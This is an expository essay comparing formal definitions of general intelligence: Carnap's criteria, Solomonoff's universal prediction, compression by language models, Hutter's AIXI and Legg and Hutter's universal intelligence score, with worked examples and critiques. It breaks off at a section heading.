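# Definitions of general intelligence: universal induction, reinforcement learning and pattern-based accounts compared

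## What a definition of intelligence must do

General intelligence is the ability to handle many different kinds of problems, as opposed to skill at one. Psychologists have tested people for it since the early 1900s, and engineers have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s, but neither profession has agreed on a definition. A smaller group of researchers has tried to settle the question with mathematics, and they disagree too. Some define intelligence as predicting what comes next, and some as earning reward in many different situations. Others define it as finding patterns, as forecasting outcomes and judging their worth, or as learning a lot from a little experience.

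Psychologists have long disagreed about how to define intelligence. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators in a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. One contributor defined intellect as the ability to respond well "from the point of view of truth or fact". In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts and received two dozen definitions (Gignac and Szodorai, *Defining intelligence*, 2024).

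### Seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), lists the 71 definitions they could find: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some of these conflict. V. A. C. Henmon includes the knowledge a person already has, while H. Woodrow defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". A child who learns quickly but knows little might therefore rank above a knowledgeable adult who learns slowly on Woodrow's definition, but below that adult on Henmon's. Anne Anastasi thought of intelligence as a set of abilities that a particular culture requires, and Arthur Jensen as one general factor behind every kind of performance.

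Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features by defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

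Some of the agreement behind Legg and Hutter's definition comes from how they sorted the material. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), their longer paper that gives the mathematics, starts from ten definitions that they consider similar in outlook and then deals with the awkward ones separately. When a definition lists faculties such as reasoning and planning, they reply that intelligence is the effect of such faculties, whatever they happen to be. They set aside Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" because it only moves the problem to the phrase "abstract thinking". They also refuse to count efficiency, so a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be *more* intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Many people in their own collection would disagree, including Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang. Gignac and Szodorai raise a different objection,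 that the goals should be new to the agent, since success at a practised task shows expertise rather than intelligence.

These differences now matter outside academia. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Similarly, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in a 2023 model, people largely agreed on what the model did but argued over whether it counted as AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

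### Carnap's four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found similar confusion over the word "probability". He proposed *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum) for scientific use. He set out the method most fully in 1950. *Explication*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the word "planet" as a modern example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight familiar planets.

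Carnap judged a replacement on four counts.

- Similarity: the new concept should work in most of the cases where people used the old one. It need not match everywhere. Zoologists took whales out of "fish" and biology was better for it.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept should be clear. "Warm" is vague, "warmer than" is better, and "25 degrees centigrade" is better still.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept should help people to state general laws or prove theorems. Temperature turns up in a great many laws.
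- Simplicity: this one comes last, and mostly serves to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the rest.

All four are matters of degree, and no explication is *the* correct one, as *Methodology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. One can only ask whether a proposal serves its purpose better than its rivals. Peter Strawson complained that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language is more precise. Strawson's worry still has some force for intelligence, because someone who wonders whether an octopus is clever may not feel that an infinite sum, however exact, answers the question.

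Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" could have the same problem, and if one camp uses it to mean foresight and another to mean success, a single formula may not cover both.

Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), applied Carnap's tests to definitions of intelligence. He admits that the tests conflict with each other and that each researcher weighs them subjectively. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses them to compare six candidates and find one that fits both humans and machines, and requires that a definition not fail badly on any of the four. Running speed over 100 metres is exact, simple and easy to measure, but it is not what people mean by intelligence. "Making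 the best use of one's memory" fails on exactness, because a computer's memory can fill up or be expanded in a way that a person's cannot. Chen divides fruitfulness into two practical questions, whether researchers can test for the thing at reasonable cost and whether the results carry over to real-world performance.

IQ meets these criteria well for people but badly for machines. IQ scores predict how people do at school, but a definition based on them leaves out infants, cats and anyone else who cannot take the test. Engineers can also write a program that solves IQ items and does little else. "Solving complex problems" is closer to ordinary usage, and Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between such problem solving and intelligence. However, whether a problem is complex depends on who is solving it.

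Chen's case against reward is weaker. A definition based on reward, Chen argues, favours the child who grabs one marshmallow now over the child who waits for more. That holds only if one counts reward a step at a time. Count the total, as Legg and Hutter do, and the patient child wins. Chen then objects that a total cannot tell foresight from luck, which is fair for one child on one afternoon and much less so for an average over many environments. (Chen's own preference is for prediction joined to the ability to benefit from it.)

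Some researchers doubt that so much precision is worth waiting for. MIRI, an AI research institute in California, gives the example of the self-driving car in its post *What is Intelligence?* Engineers argued for decades about what would qualify. In 1995 a car crossed the United States driving itself for 98.2% of the trip, and the lack of a sharp definition does not seem to have slowed the work much. The example is a good reason to start work without a definition, but it doesn't help us judge a claim that the work is finished.

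### The agent and its environment

Most formal accounts share one model, and a small game from Legg and Hutter shows all its parts. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. Then the game repeats.

The player is the *agent*. The coins and whoever tosses them and pays out are the *environment*. Each guess is an *action*, the way the coins land is an *observation*, and the dollar or nothing that follows is the *reward*, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. Action, observation and reward repeat in a cycle, and the record of everything so far is the *history*. The mathematical description of an environment specifies the probability of each observation and reward, given the history. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time, and either of the other guesses wins a quarter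 of the time.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given a history. "Always guess one" and "guess one until both coins land heads, then guess two" are both policies. A policy may involve chance, and the definition doesn't specify what carries it out, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

Legg and Hutter use a reward because they need to tell an agent its goal without assuming that it understands language, just as animal trainers use treats. Reward is only one kind of *evaluation measure*, which is any function that scores outcomes or whole histories. Another is "finish the evening with at least $5", which scores an evening 1 if the goal is met and 0 if it isn't, so winning $5 and winning $50 score the same.

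The agent also needs a *prior*, the weight it gives to each hypothesis before it has seen any data. Suppose the player gives 0.9 to a pair of fair coins and 0.1 to a two-headed pair. The best first guess is one head, which wins with probability 0.45, against 0.325 for two heads. If both coins then land heads, the weight on the two-headed pair rises to about 0.31, and two heads becomes the better guess, at 0.48 against 0.35. A player who began with only 0.01 on the two-headed coins would not switch until both coins had landed heads three times in a row. Both players reason correctly from the same tosses, but their different priors lead them to guess differently for a while.

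### Measuring simplicity

When the hypotheses could be anything, the usual way to choose a prior is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. This formula fits the data equally well, but people reject it because it is needlessly complicated.

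*Kolmogorov complexity* turns "complicated" into a number. The complexity *K*(*x*) of an object *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces *x* on some fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*:

*K*(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *U* is the reference machine and *p* is a program for it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The shortest program that prints a typical record of a trillion coin flips is about as long as the record itself.

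Giving each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −*K* produces a prior. Every extra bit of program halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. No procedure can compute *K* for every string, so no real computer can run a method that uses it exactly. The value of *K* also depends somewhat on the choice of reference machine.

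An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does, even if it does nothing.

### An ideal, a score and a test

Arguments about formal definitions of intelligence often go wrong because one person is describing a perfect agent, another is grading imperfect ones, and a third wants a test practical enough to run in a laboratory.

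Hutter's AIXI describes an ideal agent. The agent considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and how well it fits the history, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), which can't be computed. Describing an ideal agent also doesn't by itself provide a way to measure how far a dog or a chess program falls short of it.

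Ranking agents by intelligence requires a score. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence scores any agent by adding up its expected reward in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest score because it is defined to maximize it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played superb chess but could do nothing else, gets a very low one. The score is impossible to compute exactly.

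A *practical test* is a finite procedure that someone can carry out, such as the thirty short tasks that Alfred Binet gave to French children in 1905. Such tests can give ambiguous results. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The right figure depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the agent, which the benchmark cannot determine.

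Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable score by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. No one can check for every regularity, so in practice statisticians run a battery of tests. If they defined randomness as passing the battery, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter therefore think it better to keep the demanding concept and improve the tests. On Chen's reading of fruitfulness, uncomputability still counts against the score, because a definition that researchers cannot test is less useful to them. This objection leaves open whether the score describes the right thing.

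### A bet on the next symbol

One small problem brings out where the formal accounts differ. An agent has watched a source print eight symbols:

01010101

The agent is now offered a bet that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 and nothing if it is 1. If the agent accepts, it ends up either 0.4 ahead or 0.6 behind; otherwise it stays where it was. Its choice does not affect the source.

In terms of the loop, the eight symbols are the history, the two actions are to accept and to decline, and the reward is the net payment. The agent must decide how probable it is that the next symbol will be 0, and whether to accept the bet. The obvious guess is that the source will keep alternating and print a 0 next. The string also fits a source that alternates for eight symbols and then prints only 1s, and a fair coin produces it on average once in every 256 runs of eight tosses.

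## Intelligence as predicting any computable sequence

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory (the mathematics of program length), published a formula that takes any sequence of symbols and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. On the account of intelligence that grew out of this work, the formula describes an ideal predictor, and other systems are intelligent to the extent that they come close to it.

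The account is attractive because many other problems can be treated as sequence prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification, curve fitting and concept learning can all be rephrased this way. Diagnosing a patient, for instance, means predicting the last item in a long list of symptoms and diseases. They also hold that a scientific theory matters to someone who has to act because of what it predicts about future observations.

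### A weighted sum over programs

Imagine feeding a computer a program made of random bits, one coin toss per bit. Most such programs print nothing of interest, but a few print 01010101. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, since a particular program of 20 bits has probability 2⁻²⁰. Solomonoff's prior for a string *x*, written *M*(*x*), is the probability that a program tossed in this way prints something beginning with *x*:

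*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* for which *U*(*p*) begins with *x*

*U* is again the reference machine. The sum leaves out programs with surplus bits at the end, because including them would count the same program many times.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for simplicity rather than assuming it. They start by treating all programs of some great length as equally likely, in the spirit of Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits. A short program can be padded with junk to reach that length, and the shorter it is, the more ways there are to pad it. Short programs therefore get a larger share of the total probability, consistent with Occam's razor.

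As each symbol arrives, the programs that printed a different one drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their weights. The remaining programs all print the sequence so far, *x*, but may print different symbols next. The probability that *a* comes next is *M*(*xa*)/*M*(*x*), the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing *a* after *x*.

A program with a fixed output can't express "heads 70% of the time", so for random sources it is easier to write the prior as a weighted sum over computable probability distributions. Each distribution starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity. After each new symbol, we multiply each distribution's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, which can reduce a hypothesis's weight without eliminating it. The two versions of the prior agree up to a constant factor.

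### The forecast for 01010101

An example with two hypotheses shows how this works. Let "alternating, starting with 0" have weight 2⁻³ and "fair coin" have weight 2⁻². (The weights needn't add up to 1, because the division normalizes them.) The alternating hypothesis gives each symbol of 01010101 probability 1, so its weight stays the same, while the coin hypothesis gives each symbol probability ½, so its weight halves with each symbol.

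| Symbols seen | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" | Probability of "alternating" | Probability that the next symbol alternates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/1024 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

The coin starts with the larger weight but loses its lead at the first symbol. After eight symbols, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰ and "alternating" has a posterior probability of 128/129. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 128/129 plus half of the remaining 1/129, or about 0.996.

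The source that alternates for eight symbols and then prints only 1s is harder to dismiss, because it fits the data perfectly. Its only disadvantage is a longer program, which has to specify when to switch. If it has a weight of 2⁻⁹, the probability of a 0 falls to about 0.981. The full prior contains infinitely many sources that fit the data so far and then deviate, all with some weight.

### Why the errors stay bounded

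Suppose the source is deterministic and the shortest program for its whole output has *K* bits. That program contributes 2^(−*K*) to the sum, so *M* assigns every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−*K*). The probability of a segment is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to its successive symbols. Since this product stays above a fixed positive number however long the segment grows, those probabilities must approach 1.

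This becomes exact if the predictor's loss on each symbol is defined as −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that symbol. The losses never add up to more than *K* bits. If the symbols are 0s and 1s and the predictor always guesses the more probable one, a wrong guess means that the true symbol had a probability of at most ½, which adds at least one bit of loss. The predictor can therefore guess wrong at most *K* times. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the result with an endless stream of data from a fluid simulation. If the shortest program for the simulation has *N* bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than *N* errors and then predicts every symbol correctly.

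By the same argument, the total probability that the predictor puts on wrong symbols is at most *K* ln 2. In the two-hypothesis example, "alternating" starts with a third of the weight, so the limit is ln 3, or about 1.10. The actual total over the infinite sequence is about 0.97.

With a random source, the best anyone can do is to state the true probabilities. Call the true distribution *μ*. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, up to a constant,

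Σₜ **E** [ Σₐ ( *M*(*a* | history) − *μ*(*a* | history) )² ] ≤ *K*(*μ*) ln 2

The left side is the expected squared error, summed over all time steps *t* and all symbols *a*. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, this total is at most about 69, even over an infinite sequence. The proof again uses the fact that *μ* is one of the terms in the sum, so *M*(*x*) is at least 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) times *μ*(*x*), and the logarithm of *μ*(*x*)/*M*(*x*) is at most *K*(*μ*) bits. On average, this logarithm is a sum of gaps between the two forecasts, one for each time step, and each gap (in natural logarithms) is at least as large as the squared error at that step.

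These results are strong because they assume only that some computable process generates the data. The observations need not be independent, and the source may change over time. Choosing another reference machine changes the bound by a constant, and the forecasts eventually converge even with a terrible choice, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

The bounds don't show when the errors will occur. A source with a million-bit description could cause a great many errors before the predictor learns to predict it well. Also, after a run of *n* 1s, the predicted probability of a 0 is roughly 2^(−*K*(*n*)), so it jumps up whenever *n* is a simple number such as 2²⁰. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may look absurd but see some sense in being cautious at simple numbers, because real processes often change at them.

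### Why no computer can run it

Computing *M*(*x*) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print *x*. No general procedure can distinguish programs that run for a very long time before printing anything from those that run forever. One can still approximate *M*(*x*) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it prints *x*. The total rises towards *M*(*x*), but one never knows how far below it the total still is.

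A predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable source must be uncomputable. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable source that works out the predictor's forecast and then prints whichever symbol the forecast rates less likely. The predictor gets every symbol from this source wrong.

### Prediction as compression

The bit counts have a practical meaning because a good predictor is also a good compressor. Arithmetic coding, the standard method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the forecast for the first symbol. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, divides that part according to the next forecast, and repeats this until the sequence ends. It then writes down a number inside the final interval. A well-predicted sequence leaves a wide interval, which a short number can identify. Anyone with the same predictor can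 repeat the divisions and recover the sequence. The two-hypothesis predictor gives 01010101 a probability of about 0.34, so the sequence can be encoded in 1.6 bits (plus up to two for rounding), compared with 8 bits for writing it out.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) do this with ordinary compressors such as gzip by giving more probability to symbols that lengthen the compressed file less. If the file length is Kolmogorov complexity, the result is Solomonoff's predictor. They also point out that engineers already train language models to minimise the average number of bits needed to encode the next piece of text, which means they are training compressors. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) makes the same point.

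In 2006, Hutter offered a prize on this basis for compressing a file of Wikipedia text without losing any information. The file is now 1 GB. The leading entry uses a group of neural networks to predict the text bit by bit, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026).

### Neural networks as approximate predictors

Delétang and colleagues tested how general such compressors are. They had Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mostly on text, compress pictures and recorded speech in pieces of 2,048 bytes. It reduced the pictures to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. A small network trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the pictures.

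These figures leave out the size of the model, which Solomonoff's theory would count. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed 1 GB of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. With the parameters included, the total is about fourteen times the size of the original file. One can argue for counting only the training script, since rerunning it would regenerate the parameters, but then both sender and receiver have to train the model. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues later looked for networks small enough to compete with standard compressors even with their parameters included. Small models could handle several kinds of data at once, but showed little transfer to kinds missing from the training data. Chinchilla's breadth may therefore depend on its size, and a definition that counts model size would rate it lower.

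Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictor directly. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine with limits on length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict the output one symbol at a time without seeing the programs. The training data came from a limited version of Solomonoff's coin-tossing experiment, so a network that learned to predict it perfectly would converge to his forecasts as the limits were lifted. Larger networks predicted better, and large ones trained on this data transferred some of their skill to other tasks. The largest networks also matched the best possible predictor on a simpler family of random sources for which that predictor is known.

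No real network learns perfectly, and Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, left open how this affects the guarantees. Li and Teng (2026) answer this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a network's training loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by *η* bits per sequence, its extra squared error is at most *η* ln 2 when averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weight. For a single source of complexity *K*, however, the extra error can be of the order of *η* × 2^*K*. With *η* at 0.01 and *K* at 20, that is around 10,000, compared with a total error of about 14 for the ideal predictor.

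Li and Teng show that a learned predictor with excellent average scores can do badly on a rare source for a very long time. They take an opening string that almost never occurs in training and change the predictor so that it answers 50–50 for a long time afterwards. This barely affects the training loss, but a source that always begins with that string triggers the flaw every time. The predictor still succeeds eventually, because they also prove that its total squared error is finite on every computable source. But the bound on that error can grow exponentially with the source's complexity, whereas the bound for Solomonoff's predictor grows only in proportion to it. Li and Teng's remedy is to make neglected kinds of sources a fixed fraction of the training data, so that the guarantee depends on that fraction instead of on how rare the sources used to be.

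### SuperARC

In 2026 a group led by Hector Zenil at King's College London published a test of AI systems based on this account. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, wanted to avoid human questions and human answers. Their main test gives a model 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. The score is

*φ* = *δ*₁*ρ*₁ + *δ*₂*ρ*₂/10 + *δ*₃*ρ*₃/100

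Here *ρ*₁ is the share of answers that are correct and capture some rule, *ρ*₂ the share that are correct but merely list the positions of the 1s, and *ρ*₃ the share that just print the sequence back. Wrong answers add nothing to the score. Each *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the formulas get simpler relative to the sequences.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' own method got a perfect score of 1.000. The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042, entirely by listing positions. Several models that printed every sequence back scored about 0.008. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 got every answer wrong and scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning.

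That perfect score means little, because the method that earned it also sets the standard for the test, and the group itself says the method excels "by design". Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so the group estimates it by running a vast number of tiny programs, recording which short strings they print, and combining the results into estimates for longer strings.

The scores of zero are also strange, because a model could beat them by copying out its input, which systems that write working software should be able to do. These models probably attempted to infer a rule and got it wrong, and the scoring ranks a copy above a failed attempt. Copying is sometimes the right answer, since the shortest program for a sequence with no pattern is one that prints it. The models did much better when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues added sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers attributed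 this to memory of familiar sequences and used only binary ones for the main score. That is reasonable if the aim is to exclude memory, but it makes the test narrow.

All the models in the table are also older than GPT-6 Astra, the system behind the AGI claims of September 2026. The interviewer in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* mentioned the study alongside AI's apparent "massive breakthroughs in problem-solving". The low scores are decent evidence that the tested models struggled to write compact rules for unfamiliar bit strings, but weak evidence about prediction in general, which Delétang and colleagues had found language models to be good at.

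### From forecast to choice

The main objection to defining intelligence as prediction is that a pure predictor doesn't choose actions. It can assign a probability of 0.996 to the next symbol being 0, but it has no reason to accept or decline a bet on that symbol. Similarly, a system that perfectly forecast chess games but never chose a move would not be a chess player.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that choosing an action can be a separate step after prediction. They suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal prediction combined with optimal decision making, and that decision theory already covers the decision making. An agent assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In their example, a test gives a patient a 10% chance of having cancer. The loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient.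 Treatment then has an expected loss of 0.009, against 0.1 for doing nothing, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably healthy.

The reply works, but it depends on losses, which the definition leaves out. The same forecast can support opposite actions under different losses, so the losses have to come from something other than prediction. The cancer example is also an easy case because it involves a single decision with its losses already listed. When an action affects both later events and what the agent gets to observe, the agent needs a forecast for each course of action it might take and a way to compare whole futures. Hutter's AIXI adds both to Solomonoff's prior.

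## Intelligence as earning reward in many environments

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define AIXI. He and Legg later used the same idea to score ordinary agents by how much reward they can earn in many environments.

Legg and Hutter allow that something could be intelligent in the abstract without having a goal, or without wanting to pursue one. But they argue that nobody could observe its intelligence, and that it would make no practical difference. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) makes the stronger claim that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence, from creativity to language, can be described as maximizing something, so a theory of maximizing agents is enough.

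### How AIXI chooses

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. Running one of these programs with different actions shows what each course of action would lead to. At every step, AIXI looks for the policy *p* that maximizes

Σ 2^(−length(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*), summed over all programs *q* that fit the history

*V*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward that policy *p* would earn in environment *q* from now until the end of the agent's life. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats the calculation.

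AIXI learns through the condition on *q*, which keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions so far, print exactly the observations and rewards it received. The factor 2^(−length(*q*)) is Solomonoff's prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI more compactly as the best policy for a mixture of all the environments, each weighted by its prior.

In the bet on 01010101, the "alternating" and "fair coin" hypotheses together give a probability of about 0.996 that the next symbol is 0. Accepting wins 0.4 with that probability and otherwise loses 0.6, so its expected reward is 0.996 × 0.4 − 0.004 × 0.6, or about 0.396. Declining earns 0, so AIXI accepts. If we add the source that switches to 1s after eight symbols, the probability falls to 0.981 and the expected reward to 0.381, so AIXI still accepts. It would decline only if the probability fell below 0.6.

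The bet ends after one step, but most problems require looking further ahead. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns nothing, so an agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom. But climbing lets the agent slide down in the next cycle, which earns 16 times as much as resting in that cycle would. Although all the rewards halve from one cycle to the next, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two cycles.

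Maximizing total reward also makes AIXI explore when exploring raises its expected reward. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.4, a second button always gives 1; otherwise, it never gives anything. With one press left, the first button is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.4. With ten presses left, the agent should try the second button and go back to the first if it gives nothing. This plan has an expected reward of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.7, against 5 for pressing the first button ten times.

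### Why acting is harder than predicting

When a program of *K* bits generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff's predictor guesses wrong at most *K* times. Hutter shows that agents can't have a similar guarantee. One of his examples works like a password: one output earns a reward of 1 and every other output earns 0. The predictor learns the right answer whenever it guesses a 0 or 1 wrongly, but a wrong output here rules out only itself. An agent may therefore have to try nearly all the possibilities, and there can be about 2^*K* of them. For *K* = 20 that is about a million mistakes instead of 20.

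Some mistakes are also permanent. Hutter imagines two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. However intelligent an agent is, it can't be sure of doing well if it doesn't know which environment it is in.

AIXI therefore can't match, in every environment, an agent that knew the environment from the start. What it maximizes is expected reward averaged over environments with the universal prior. (With a badly chosen universal prior, it may never learn to act optimally, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).)

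### Computable versions and other variants

AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*. In a formal ordering of agents that he defines, AIXI*tl* ranks at least as high as any other agent with a program of at most *l* bits and a computing time of at most *t*. Its own computing time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, which is about 10³⁰ times *t* when *l* is 100.

MC-AIXI, developed by Joel Veness, Hutter and others, is more practical. It predicts from a limited stretch of recent history and plans by simulating a sample of possible futures. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reports that MC-AIXI learned from rewards alone, without being given the rules, to play noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

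Other variants change what the agent predicts or maximizes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an agent called AIQI, which forecasts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps instead of modelling the environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops the reward signal and lets AIXI maximize other functions of the whole history. To guarantee that a best policy exists, the function must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly.

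### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent *π* as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all computable environments *μ* whose total reward never exceeds 1

*K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is now the expected total reward over an unlimited number of steps. Legg and Hutter argue for each part of the formula.

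This definition uses a reward signal because building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment can reward anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

A measure that adds up rewards must specify how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but the second catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. The usual method multiplies each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, which is too short for some tasks. A factor closer to 1 extends this range but still limits it. Legg and Hutter want a definition without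 an adjustable setting, so they limit the total reward in each environment to 1 and let the environment determine when it arrives.

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment because they consider flexibility essential to intelligence. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They exclude uncomputable environments because many of them have no finite description, and no computer could run a test in one. They also argue that no known law of physics is uncomputable, so the restriction probably doesn't exclude the real world.

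Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use an imagined game to justify giving simpler ones more weight. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by the 13th note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still think yes is the intelligent answer, so they want a score that rewards agents on average for preferring simple explanations, even if this sometimes leads to disaster.

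The formula ranks simple agents much as one would expect. A random agent does badly. An agent that records which action has earned the best rewards after each observation does better, and one that also takes account of its last two actions does better still, because it can learn when alternating between two actions earns reward. Looking two rewards ahead improves the score again, because the agent can then discover the slide. All of these learners should outscore Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would rank. They pointed out that much of the human brain specializes in information from human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

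The score does not depend on how an agent works. If an impossibly large table of stored answers earned the same rewards as a person, it would have the same universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about what a machine can do.

### Two agents compared

Suppose there are only two environments, one of complexity 3 and one of complexity 10.

| Agent | Reward at complexity 3 (weight 0.125) | Reward at complexity 10 (weight 0.00098) | Score |
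|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.113 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

Agent B has the higher average reward, 0.75 against 0.45, and a perfect result in the more complex environment. But that result adds less than 0.001 to B's score, so A still scores much higher. B would overtake A only if it had perfect results in 52 environments of complexity 10 and A earned nothing in any of them.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this weighting gives simple environments far too much influence. By their estimate, the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the total weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would score poorly. An agent that solved every problem below 20 bits and none above would get an excellent score, but they doubt that it would be more intelligent than one that did reasonably well everywhere.

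They also object to the limit on total reward. An environment usually needs a longer program to delay much of its reward, so simple environments tend to give most of it early. This favours agents that act hastily over those that take time to learn.

### Sampling random programs

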